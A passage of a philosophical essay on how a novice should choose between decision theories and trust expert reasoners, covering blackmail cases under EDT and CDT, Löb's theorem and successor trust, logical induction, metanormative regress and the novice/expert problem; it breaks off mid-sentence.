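EDT has a similar weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent's response demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Under EDT, an agent that receives the demand should pay, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. Agents that pay lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for agents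 that refuse. An agent following EDT that anticipated this situation would therefore want to rewrite itself to refuse.

These cases matter to a novice choosing an adviser because an appointment works much like a rewrite. Suppose the researcher has already studied a novice instead of a program, and the novice can hand the response over to someone who follows FDT and will refuse to pay. A novice who follows CDT and is sure the attack is coming would pay almost $50 million to prevent this person from handling the response, while one who follows FDT would appoint them. Greater intelligence wouldn't make the two novices agree, since neither has made an arithmetic mistake. The theory a person starts with affects which reasoner they will regard as an improvement on themselves.

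### The causal theorist's reply

Many causal decision theorists accept that it is rational to defect against one's own copy. They can reply that choosing well is different from being the kind of agent who fares well. A rational agent rewrites its code before the copying, when doing so has good effects, but not afterwards, when it has only bad ones. This advice is consistent because the two acts have different effects. In Retro Blackmail, the agent suffers because of what someone read in its code, and changing the code later won't alter what they read.

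Soares and Fallenstein maintain that anyone facing an opponent who is certain to act identically would do better to cooperate. That is true if we compare both players cooperating with both defecting. But a causal theorist holds the opponent's action fixed when comparing the two choices, and by that comparison defecting is better. The example refutes causal decision theory only if we assume that the first comparison is the right one.

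The dispute also arises with imperfect copies. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90% of the time, agents who cooperate average 1.8 and agents who defect average 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators do better whenever the matching rate is above 75%. A causal theorist will accept these averages too, but deny that they show which act is rational.

This is a good defence of CDT as an account of rational acts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to delegate. Delegating means choosing what kind of agent will act on one's behalf, so the choice should depend on how well that kind of agent fares. On the causal theorist's view, it can be rational to appoint an agent who will act irrationally, so a reasoner can be a good choice without having the correct decision theory. A novice who wants the best results and one who wants to know which theory is true may therefore need different reasoners.

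### The ideal is still missing

Soares and Fallenstein prefer to start from Dai's updateless decision theory. An agent following it selects a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. In one version, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each. In Retro Blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is a proof that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, because the instance that the researcher simulates would also refuse, but there is no such proof for a policy of paying. So the agent refuses.

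This version fails on an almost trivial case. Suppose a program's possible outputs are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code simply outputs Low. We ask the procedure which output would be best for this program. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't output Med. In standard logic a false assumption implies anything, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. It may therefore name Med as the best output, when the right answer is High. To avoid this, we would need a theory of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't actually give. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of this and weren't sure that one exists.

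They also describe a game in which greater ability is a handicap. A human and an agent following updateless decision theory each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a superb predictor and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Its prediction is correct, but it earns a ninth of what the human does.

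An ideal reasoner of this type would also need suitable initial beliefs. The LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an agent has to decide in advance how much its later choices should depend on new information, and that any rule for deciding this depends on its beliefs at the time. Updateless agents with different initial beliefs may therefore commit to conflicting policies.

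### Asking what people would have wanted

Soares and Fallenstein suggest a fallback, based on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in case nobody solves these problems before someone builds a very capable AI system. The system would work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think, instead of choosing one by its own judgement. An AI that started with CDT would then aim for the theory that human reflection would lead to, not the successor that CDT favours.

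They immediately object that working out what people would have wanted, and acting on the answer, involves decisions that people must already trust the system to make.

The objection is weaker against the part of the task that is ordinary prediction. If a system repeatedly predicts what a group of philosophers will conclude after a year of discussion, that is some reason to believe its forecast of what they would conclude after a century. Checking the one-year forecasts doesn't require agreement about Newcomb's problem.

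Other parts are harder to check. Someone has to decide whose reflection counts, what information these people would have, and when their imagined discussion should end. If half of them would endorse CDT and half FDT, the system needs a way to combine the two, which raises the earlier disputes about hedging again. The system also has to act while it is still investigating. If it follows CDT in the meantime and someone tries Retro Blackmail, it will conclude that switching to a theory that refuses to pay would leave it much worse off, even if people would have wanted that theory.

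The research agenda gives a more general reason for caution. Delegating a crucial task is risky before one understands exactly what the task is. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning. Before that theory existed, it would have been much harder to ask for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim, or to recognise them. By this standard, decision theory isn't yet understood well enough to delegate. The indirect approach might still reduce how much a novice has to take on trust, since a system may be more reliable at predicting what people would conclude than at judging which theory is correct.

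### Löb's theorem

Even if the novice and the reasoner already agree about decision theory, the novice still has to trust the reasoning. Mathematical logic limits this kind of trust.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust between proof systems. One system trusts another about a statement if it can prove that, if the other system proves the statement, then the statement is true. One might expect every good system to trust itself in this sense. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can trust itself only about statements that it can already prove. If $\Box P$ means that the system $T$ proves $P$, the theorem is

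$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The argument uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$ is true". Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ can also prove that it proves $L$, and by combining this with $L$ it can prove $P$. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $P$".
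2. We assumed that $T$ trusts itself about $P$, so it proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true". Putting the two together, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$ is true".
3. But that is just what $L$ means, so $T$ has proved $L$.
4. $T$ can therefore prove that it proves $L$, and $P$ follows.

Let $P$ be the statement that 0 = 1. If a system $T$ proved "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", it would also prove $P$. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

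In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored what this means for agents. An agent that acts only when it has proved that the act is safe might want to switch on a more intelligent successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't check the successor's every act in advance, because if it could foresee them all, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It needs a general argument that those acts will be safe, much as Deep Blue's programmers needed a general argument about their chess computer. According to *Vingean reflection*, they couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood its search well enough to believe that it would play to win.

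The agent's general argument would be that the successor acts only after proving an act safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so its acts will be safe. The agent can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true, because the two have the same axioms. It could prove this for a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but that successor would in turn need a successor with still weaker axioms. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

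*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding this problem by forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to find proofs. The paper also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which every agent in an infinite sequence can justify switching on the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a set level.

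Löb's theorem can also help agents to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. When two such programs meet, a proof that both will cooperate would cause both to cooperate. So the claim that both will cooperate is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The programs don't need to be copies, or to check whether they are. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the result to programs with limited time and memory. But each program has to trust the other about only one move in one game, which is much less trust than a novice grants when handing over a whole class of decisions.

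### Self-trust in logical induction

People mostly trust each other to a degree, without proof, so probabilities may be a better model. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a program called a logical inductor that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount.

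Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist and that they come to trust their own future opinions. Roughly, for a statement $\varphi$,

$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

If a logical inductor learns that its later probability for a statement will be above 0.8, its present probability should rise to at least about 0.8. This condition is very similar to Total Trust, with the later self as the expert, and is stronger than expecting one's opinion to stay the same on average. A reasoner with probability 0.5 for a statement could expect to become certain of it if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true, like the backward expert, and its expected later probability would still be 0.5.

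The formula is only approximate because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.8". Anyone who learns that the later probability is above 0.8 knows the sentence is false and should give it a probability near 0. The actual theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the present self never learns exactly which side of 0.8 the later probability is on.

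Logical inductors therefore have much of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to proof systems. Using probabilities doesn't guarantee this, since Soares and Fallenstein reported in their agenda that many of the obstacles for proof systems carried over to early probabilistic logics. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors also describes their long-run behaviour, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that its guarantees may take a very long time to apply.

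They illustrate a related result with the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he begins to believe new ones before he can check them. A novice can come to trust a founder's mathematics in the same way. But Hardy's trust depends on eventually being able to prove some of the claims, and no proof will show that a founder's theory assigns a gamble the value a rational person should.

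Garrabrant and colleagues also note that a logical inductor isn't a decision-making algorithm and may not have good beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. FDT needs such beliefs to evaluate the actions that an agent's algorithm won't select.

### Trusting another agent's decisions

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when offered a particular set of modifications. A CDT agent about to meet its copy doesn't trust its later self in this sense, because it would prefer to modify that self to cooperate.

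Demski and colleagues prove that an agent following a version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as its payoff depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one, so by assumption it has the same payoff. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self to work something out.

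Demski and colleagues' more realistic theorem is about an agent that makes one choice at a time without knowing what it will choose later. It requires much stronger assumptions, including that the agent does not underestimate how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft, tries to do without this assumption by allowing errors that shrink, on average, as the agent learns.

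Both theorems are about whether followers of updateless decision theory would trust themselves by their own calculations. As with Pettigrew's test, such self-trust is a point in the theory's favour, but it doesn't give a follower of CDT a reason to trust them.

Some recent work settles for less than complete trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds that guarantees about self-modifying systems can't hold in every case if the systems are unbounded, but that designers can recover them by imposing bounds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as a public, verifiable record of an agent's reliability, and trust as a threshold that the delegator sets for each task. This approach makes sense for tasks where everyone agrees on what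 success is, but there is no such agreement about Newcomb's problem.

Even perfect proofs don't establish that a reasoner's decision theory can be trusted. Suppose two reasoners have the same axioms, but one follows CDT and the other FDT, and each has to decide how to play against its own copy. Both can prove that the copy will do whatever they do, that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, and that defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating against any fixed action. Each can check the other's proofs and find no mistakes. The CDT reasoner will still defect, while the FDT reasoner will cooperate. A novice could accept every theorem that either of them proves and still not know which of them should make the choice.

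## Stopping the regress of rules for choosing rules

A novice who can't find a reasoner to trust with the choice between decision theories has to act while still unsure which theory is correct. Rita's coin toss, for example, is worth 48 under EU and 24 under REU with $r(p) = p^2$, while her sticker is worth 32. Suppose her credence is now 0.4 in EU and 0.6 in REU. Under the rule called My Favourite Theory, she follows the theory she thinks most probable and keeps the sticker. If she instead maximises Expected Choiceworthiness, the average of the theories' values weighted by her credences, the toss is worth 33.6 and she gambles. She needs a way to choose between these rules, and she may also be unsure how to make that choice.

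The regress starts with level-one theories such as EU and REU, which turn uncertainty about the world into a value for each option. A level-two rule does the same with uncertainty about level-one theories, a level-three rule with uncertainty about level-two rules, and so on. If someone who is unsure at one level needs a rule from the next level before they can choose rationally, and people are unsure at every level, then nobody ever chooses rationally. The second condition is hard to deny. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, quotes Andrew Sepielli's remark that hardly anyone is certain even about morality, let alone about eighth-order uncertainty.

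Philosophers have replied to the regress either that the verdicts converge as one goes up the levels, or that people don't need a rule at every level. Even if a reply succeeds, the circularity may remain, because a person can stop looking for further rules and still use a theory to decide how much to trust its own founder.

### Verdicts that settle

Russell describes a simple case in which uncertainty about a rule turns out to be harmless. Suppose Rita has credence 0.4 in EU, 0.4 in REU and 0.2 in Expected Choiceworthiness itself. If $x$ is the value of the coin toss under Expected Choiceworthiness, then $x$ appears in its own definition:

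$$x = 0.4 \times 48 + 0.4 \times 24 + 0.2x$$

So $0.8x = 28.8$ and $x = 36$, the same value as when Rita divided her credence equally between EU and REU and gave the rule none. If a founder of the rule persuaded her to raise her credence in it to 0.9, leaving 0.05 each for EU and REU, the answer would still be 36. But if she deferred completely and became certain of the rule, there would be no other theories' values to average, and the equation would become $x = x$, which every number satisfies.

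This works because Rita is considering only one hedging rule. Philip Trammell, in work published in 2021, proved a much more general result for people who have rival rules at every level. The idea is that someone can apply EU or REU to any kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty about theories. At level two, EU's counterpart averages the level-one values, while REU's counterpart gives extra weight to the lower one. If Rita has credence 0.5 in each at every level, REU's counterpart values the coin toss at 24 + (0.25 × 24) = 30 on level two. Continuing in the same way gives these values:

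| Level | EU or its counterpart | REU or its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 33 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 32.25 | 31.875 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach 32, the value of the sticker, so Rita should be indifferent between keeping it and gambling. She would never find this out by going up a few levels and stopping, because at every level EU's counterpart favours the gamble and REU's favours the sticker. She would have to work out the limit, which takes a few lines of algebra. Trammell makes this point with an example that has the same proportions.

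According to the theorem, the value of each option settles on a single number under these conditions:

- The person gives credence to finitely many theories, and each assigns every option a value on a common scale.
- Every theory compromises. If an option's possible values differ, the theory gives it a value strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- Every theory is continuous, so small changes in the values it starts from make only small changes in its verdict.
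- The same theory is correct at every level, so the person's credences are also the same at every level.

The proof tracks the lowest and highest values that an option gets at each level. Since every theory compromises, the lowest value keeps rising and the highest keeps falling, so each approaches a limit. If the two limits were different, applying the theories to the limiting values would narrow the range between them by some definite amount. By continuity, applying the theories to values close enough to the limits would narrow the range by nearly as much, making it smaller than the gap between the limits. That is impossible because the range always contains both limits, so the limits must be the same.

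Trammell also proves a version without the last two conditions. The range may then remain open after infinitely many levels, and people can disagree about what to do next. But they can treat this disagreement as uncertainty at a new level, above all the finite ones, and continue from there. The range can't keep narrowing through all of these further levels, so it must eventually close.

The theorem gives a founder's word a surprising amount of influence. Let $w$ be Rita's credence in EU at every level, with the rest in REU. The value of the coin toss then settles at

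$$24 + \frac{24w^2}{1 - w + w^2}$$

which is more than 32 only if $w$ is more than 1/2. Under Expected Choiceworthiness, she should gamble if $w$ is more than 1/3. Suppose Buchak's testimony raises Rita's credence in REU from 0.4 to 0.6. If Rita simply averages the two theories, she gambles before and after hearing it. If she goes all the way up the levels, the value of the toss falls from about 35.4 to about 29.1, and she keeps her sticker. Buchak's word counts for more here because it affects how Rita handles her uncertainty about the coin, how she handles her uncertainty about theories, and so on upwards.

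Trammell's result thus ends the regress for Rita but does not resolve the circularity. It takes her credences as given, but she started by asking how far Buchak's word should move them.

The regress also returns if one of the theories allows no compromise, as with Maximin, which values an option at its worst possible outcome. Trammell imagines a gamble with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of 0, and a rival option that certainly gives 0.0001. Someone has credence 0.99 in expected value and 0.01 in Maximin at every level. Maximin's verdict on the gamble is always 0, so expected value's verdict falls from 0.99 to 0.99², then 0.99³, and so on. By level 917 it is below 0.0001, and the person should take the certain 0.0001. A founder of Maximin would therefore need to win only 1% of a novice's credence to control the choice. If the novice also has some credence in Maximax, which values an option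 at its best possible outcome, the range of verdicts never narrows.

Trammell points out that compromise can be enough even if a novice believes in uncompromising theories at most levels, as long as levels where every theory compromises keep recurring. But Tarsney objects that many popular rules break the theorem's conditions. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise, since it adopts the favourite's value even when that is the highest or lowest, and many other theories rank options without giving them numbers. A perfect calculator would also probably have some credence in infinitely many rules. Trammell concedes that people may seldom or never be certain that the conditions hold. The theorem also assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the act, so it doesn't address the dispute between CDT and its rivals.

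### A norm that binds whatever one believes

Tarsney's own answer is that some norms apply even to people who doubt them. Tarsney calls a norm internal if it applies only to people who are confident enough of it or of its verdict, and external if it applies to people whatever they think of it. If every norm were internal, someone with doubts at every level could never act rationally, because no norm would apply until a higher one dealt with their doubts about it. Unlimited time and computing power wouldn't help, since calculation alone doesn't show which norms are correct. Tarsney finds it absurd that such a person could never act rationally, and infers that at least one norm is external.

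A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. The correct account of rationality presumably applies even to people who reject it. Suppose instead that a norm applied only to people with a credence of at least 0.5 in its verdict. Someone with credence 0.47 that they must take a bet could then become certain that they needn't just by noticing their own credence, which shouldn't be enough to settle a question about rationality.

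Tarsney thinks a single external norm, the enkratic principle, is enough to stop the regress. The principle roughly requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. In its simplest form, if someone is certain that they have most reason to take an option, they must take it. To cover people who are unsure, Tarsney uses a more general version, on which they should take an option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how much objective reason there is to take it.

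A 2019 draft of Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* compares this regress to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A is true then B is, but won't conclude B until Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise. The longer argument then needs another rule. The usual moral is that people have to follow some rules of inference without first adding them to their premises. Tarsney suggests that the enkratic principle has the same role in choosing.

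The principle treats a founder's word very differently than the hedging rules do. Although it has nearly the same name as Expected Choiceworthiness, it averages over a person's beliefs about what there is reason to do and ignores their beliefs about what is rational. Rita already knows how good the mug and the sticker are. Apart from the coin, she is unsure only about how a rational person handles risk, and on Tarsney's view that uncertainty has no effect on what she should do. Averaging gives 48 for the gamble, so she should gamble, even if Buchak then convinces her that REU is correct. Buchak could still change what Rita should do by changing her mind about how good the mug is.

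This ends the regress, but it helps Rita only if she knows which version of the principle applies to her. Tarsney uses averaging as an example and allows that the correct version might permit other attitudes to risk. If the correct version used REU's formula, Rita should keep the sticker. Choosing between these versions is the same task as choosing between EU and REU. The 2019 draft concedes that, on this view, norms of rationality can't help people with their uncertainty about rationality. So a founder's word can't change the standard that applies to Rita, but to learn what that standard is, she still has to decide how far to believe the founder.

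Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Suppose people have most reason to take whichever option pays more given the actual contents. Then a novice can be certain that this option is taking both boxes, and even the simplest form of the enkratic principle requires it. Founders of FDT would reject this account of reasons, because they don't hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing the options. So the novice can't apply the principle without taking a side on what gives people reason to choose an option.

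A more basic objection to Tarsney's view is that it is odd to call people irrational for following the rule that their evidence supports. They may have read strong arguments against averaging and be almost certain of a rival rule. The draft replies that acting rationally matters only because it usually leads people to do what they have reason to do, so believing that an act is irrational needn't count against doing it. This reply is consistent but likely to persuade only those who already think that rationality matters so little for its own sake.

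Brian Weatherson defends a broader externalism, on which the correct first-level norms bind everyone and no higher rules govern doubts about them. He argues that any theory imposes a standard that somebody could reject in good faith, so the standard might as well be about what is really valuable, not about how to manage uncertainty.

Tarsney's main objection uses a case from Abelard Podgorski. An agent gives two moral theories equal credence and can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. Under each theory, one outcome is worth 1 and the other −2, but the theories disagree about which outcome is better. The risky option therefore has an expected value of −0.5 under either theory, and on Weatherson's view the agent must take the safe one. But suppose the agent also knows that each outcome will occur only if the theory that favours it is true. The risky option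 is then certain to be worth 1, but on Weatherson's view the agent must still turn it down, despite knowing that it is better. Tarsney's principle avoids this because it averages over theories and outcomes together.

In Rita's case, though, the two kinds of externalism agree. Both imply that if EU is correct, she should gamble, however persuasive Buchak is. Russell's account gives founders more influence. It makes what Rita should do depend on the values that EU and REU each give her options, and on her credences in the two theories, so Buchak's testimony about REU matters. But opinions about how to combine those values make no difference, because the correct way of combining them applies whether or not Rita believes in it. So she should give weight to a founder of REU but not to a founder of a hedging rule. Russell accepts that people can't always know what they should do.

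Michael Titelbaum holds that false beliefs about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. If REU is false, then a novice who believes it on Buchak's word has made a mistake of rationality, even if Buchak has an excellent record and the novice has heard no one else. If REU is true, the same goes for a novice who believes Pettigrew's denial. One might try to stop the regress by also requiring rational people to be certain of every truth about rationality, since they would then have no doubts to deal with. Tarsney notes that Titelbaum rules out only false beliefs, not all uncertainty. Neither version helps a novice who doesn't already know which theory is true, because neither gives the novice a way to find out whose belief is irrational.

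### Rules that exempt themselves

A closely related problem arises in the literature on disagreement, where the disputed rule is itself about deference. Conciliationism is the view that people who disagree with their peers, meaning people with the same evidence and about the same ability, should move towards those peers' opinions. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) argues that this view can't apply to every subject, because able philosophers disagree about conciliationism too.

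For example, suppose a novice follows the rule of meeting peers halfway. The novice has credence 0.8 in rain and a peer has 0.2, so the rule gives 0.5. But the novice is certain of the rule, while the peer is certain that people should stand firm instead. By the same rule, the novice's credence in it should fall to 0.5. A novice evenly divided between moving to 0.5 and staying at 0.8 might reasonably settle on 0.65. The rule has led to two different credences in rain, 0.5 when the novice applies it directly and 0.65 when the novice first applies it to itself.

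Elga thinks this problem threatens any fundamental rule for forming beliefs, not just conciliationism. A consumer magazine, in an example Elga takes from Lewis, can't consistently recommend one toaster and also recommend trusting a rival that rates another higher. It must therefore rank itself above any magazine that contradicts it. In the same way, Elga argues, a fundamental rule must not lead its followers to believe it is wrong, whatever evidence they get. Elga concludes that conciliationists should yield to their peers on most subjects but not on conciliationism itself.

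An obvious objection is that this exemption is arbitrary. Elga replies that every fundamental rule needs one, not just conciliationism. Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, finds this reply incomplete. The usual reason to yield is that a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has made a mistake, and that seems just as true when the disagreement is about conciliationism. Someone who accepts the exemption must reject this reasoning, and then needs a new reason to yield about anything else.

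John Pittard offers a way to stop the regress. Blessenohl illustrates it with two peers, Alice, who is a conciliationist, and Bob, who isn't. If Alice becomes less confident in conciliationism because Bob rejects it, she defers to his conclusion but reaches hers by a principle that he thinks is false. If she stays as confident as before, she doesn't defer to his conclusion, but she avoids relying on that principle. Neither response is clearly more deferential, so her commitment to deference gives her no reason to become less confident.

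Blessenohl replies that conciliationists value deference because of the evidence that disagreement provides, and that this evidence doesn't support treating the two kinds of deference as equal. Pittard's argument also fails if Bob has some doubts about conciliationism but doesn't reject it outright. Conciliationism would then lead Alice to lower her confidence somewhat, and the inconsistency would return. Among later, harsher critics, Dixon (2024) argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that the view will always undermine itself and that philosophers should give it up.

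A novice could still adopt a deference rule with an exemption like Elga's, such as "On any question except whether this rule is correct, move your credence halfway towards the expert's. On whether this rule is correct, don't let experts' opinions change your credence." The exemption wouldn't stop the novice from moving halfway towards a founder's credence in the founder's theory, because the rule doesn't mention decision theory.

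But most novices would want a better reason to defer than a fixed instruction to go halfway. Suppose a novice defers to people only when deferring has the highest expected utility. This rule depends on EU. If Buchak persuades the novice to accept REU instead, the novice must also reject the reasoning that led them to listen to Buchak. Like Alice, they have deferred to someone's conclusion by a method that person rejects. To make the rule stable, the novice would have to exempt EU from deference as well, and Buchak's word would then give them no reason to abandon it. A novice who starts from REU could exempt REU for the same reason, and would then have no reason to abandon it on Pettigrew's word.

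An exemption that broad ends the regress but makes the circle worse, because it protects each novice from the experts most likely to correct them. Since Elga's argument covers all evidence, not just testimony, a founder's arguments couldn't lead the novice to reject the exempt theory either.

The novice can reduce the damage by exempting as little as possible. Conditionalising is a good candidate for exemption, since followers of both EU and REU can use it to revise their beliefs. A novice who exempts only conditionalising can treat Buchak's endorsement of REU as evidence, and can move towards or away from REU without giving up the rule. How far to move depends on how likely Buchak would be to endorse REU if it were false.

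### Stopping without a further decision

In practice, people stop asking how to decide long before they reach level three. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* is about what makes it rational to stop. Before making any decision, a person could deliberate about which alternatives to consider, how long to think and which rule to apply. Lin argues that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that a person may stop once more deliberation about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available options. Tarsney considers this another kind of externalism, because a person can meet the standard for stopping without having settled on a rule about when to stop.

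Lin's standard is easier to meet than one that requires stopping at the best possible moment. Suppose Rita is again evenly divided between EU and REU, and the oracle now charges a fee. Under Russell's conditional rule, she should pay up to 4, but under EU or REU, she shouldn't ask even if it is free. To find the best moment to stop looking for advice, Rita would have to choose between these rules, which would restart the regress. But asking isn't clearly better than gambling at once, because if REU is correct and the coin lands heads, gambling pays 96 and asking leaves her with 32. So by Lin's standard, it seems she may stop here and choose.

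Barton Lipman took nearly the opposite approach in 1991, adding levels until further ones made no difference. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the idea with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Their basic problem is to choose an amount. A larger problem adds the ways they could work out the amount, and a still larger one adds ways of choosing among those methods. Lipman showed that after enough enlargements, usually uncountably many, the problem covers every option the person has, including every kind of deliberation. The rational course is to take the best option in this final problem and do whatever follows from it.

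Thorstad objects that the final problem has little to do with the one people face. Each enlargement makes the problem much harder to solve, and the benefits soon dwindle. A novice who turned to a founder to save time can't first survey uncountably many levels of deliberation. Lipman's construction may show that a best way to decide exists, but a novice could use Lin's standard.

Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, proposes a way of reasoning that never requires the regress to start. A person constructs an argument for doing something and acts on it unless they find a better one. In Loui's example, someone is thinking of renting an Alfa Romeo, and there is a 40% chance that their department will pay. Given the expense and the pleasure of the drive, they value renting it at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected value is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −1) = 3.4, compared with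 2 for an economy car. Then they remember that the head of department won't like it. The values fall to 8 and −4, so renting the Alfa is worth only 0.8, less than the economy car. The later argument defeats the earlier one because it takes more into account. If the person had run out of time before thinking of the head of department, they would have rented the Alfa and, on Loui's view, have acted on a reason, though not on the best one. People may also think about which arguments to look for, but they don't have to.

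A novice can argue for accepting REU on the grounds that Buchak is an expert and endorses it. A better-informed argument adds that she founded REU and that other experts reject it, and this argument supports a weaker conclusion. The novice can act on the best argument they have found so far without a general theory of testimony.

The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on the limits of time and attention. Tarsney's version of the regress is about someone who can think instantly and without effort, and who is still unsure about the norms after doing all the thinking there is to do. Sepielli's treatment of ordinary people runs into a related problem. Sepielli distinguishes doubts that people would admit to if asked from doubts that they feel while acting. A guitarist may not be willing to bet their life on how the strings are tuned, but can play a chord without hesitation, whereas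 on a banjo they would have to stop and think. People can often act on a rule in the same way. Sepielli concedes that although this explains how people manage to act, it doesn't show that they aren't being reckless.

Where a novice stops can also affect which theory they accept. One who runs out of time after talking to Buchak may accept REU, while one who talks to Pettigrew instead may accept EU. Both may have stopped rationally by Lin's standard, since deliberating further about how to decide may have been no better than choosing. But neither has gained a reason to think that the expert they happened to hear was the right one to believe.

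## Judging a founder without using the founder's theory

A novice who has heard two founders contradict each other needs a reason to believe one over the other, and that reason should not come from either founder's theory. The novice can look for evidence that the rival theories treat alike, and there is a good deal of it. Followers of EU and REU can revise their beliefs in the same way, so they can agree about what a piece of testimony shows even when they would bet on it differently. A novice can also find out that a founder has misquoted an opponent without having a view on Newcomb's problem. If there is enough evidence like this, the novice can avoid using a founder's theory to decide whether to trust that founder.

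Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the best-known account of how a novice might gather evidence about which expert to trust. The novice faces two experts who disagree, and has no trusted opinions of their own on the subject. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can assess two eyewitnesses who disagree about it by finding out whether each was there and how good their eyesight is. For intellectual experts, Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

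### Goldman's tests applied to a founder

A novice can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, so the argument itself rarely gives the novice much reason to accept its conclusion. But the novice can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. This is a particular problem with founders, who have usually heard the standard objections many times and will have fluent answers whether or not the theory is correct. The novice learns more when a founder has had years to answer an objection and still has no reply.

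Credentials help screen out cranks. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered a field's methods and basic facts. But philosophers can think highly of a founder's work and still reject the theory. A university post is some evidence that Buchak and Pettigrew are both competent, but it doesn't help us decide which of them is right.

The test of interests counts against founders, who have reputations and years of work at stake. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. But a critic who has spent a career defending EU also has a stake, and a novice can use interests to choose between experts only when one side's interests are worse.

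Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. A founder's claims about rationality never become easy to check in this way. In Newcomb's problem, for example, anyone can see who left with a million, but not whether they chose rationally.

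Bach reports in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* that experts in stockbroking, clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting generally do no better than novices, and that researchers blame the poor feedback these experts get in training. Philosophers also get little feedback, so some of them argue that philosophers' theories and intuitions deserve no more credence than a novice's. Bach defends philosophers' expertise. But if the argument is right, a novice has no reason to defer to Buchak's intuition that it can be rational to turn down the coin toss, since the novice's own intuition is worth as much.

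### What a founder's endorsement is worth

Even without a track record, a novice can ask how likely the founder would be to endorse the theory if it were false. Let $T$ be the claim that the theory is correct and $E$ the founder's endorsement. Conditionalising on the endorsement gives

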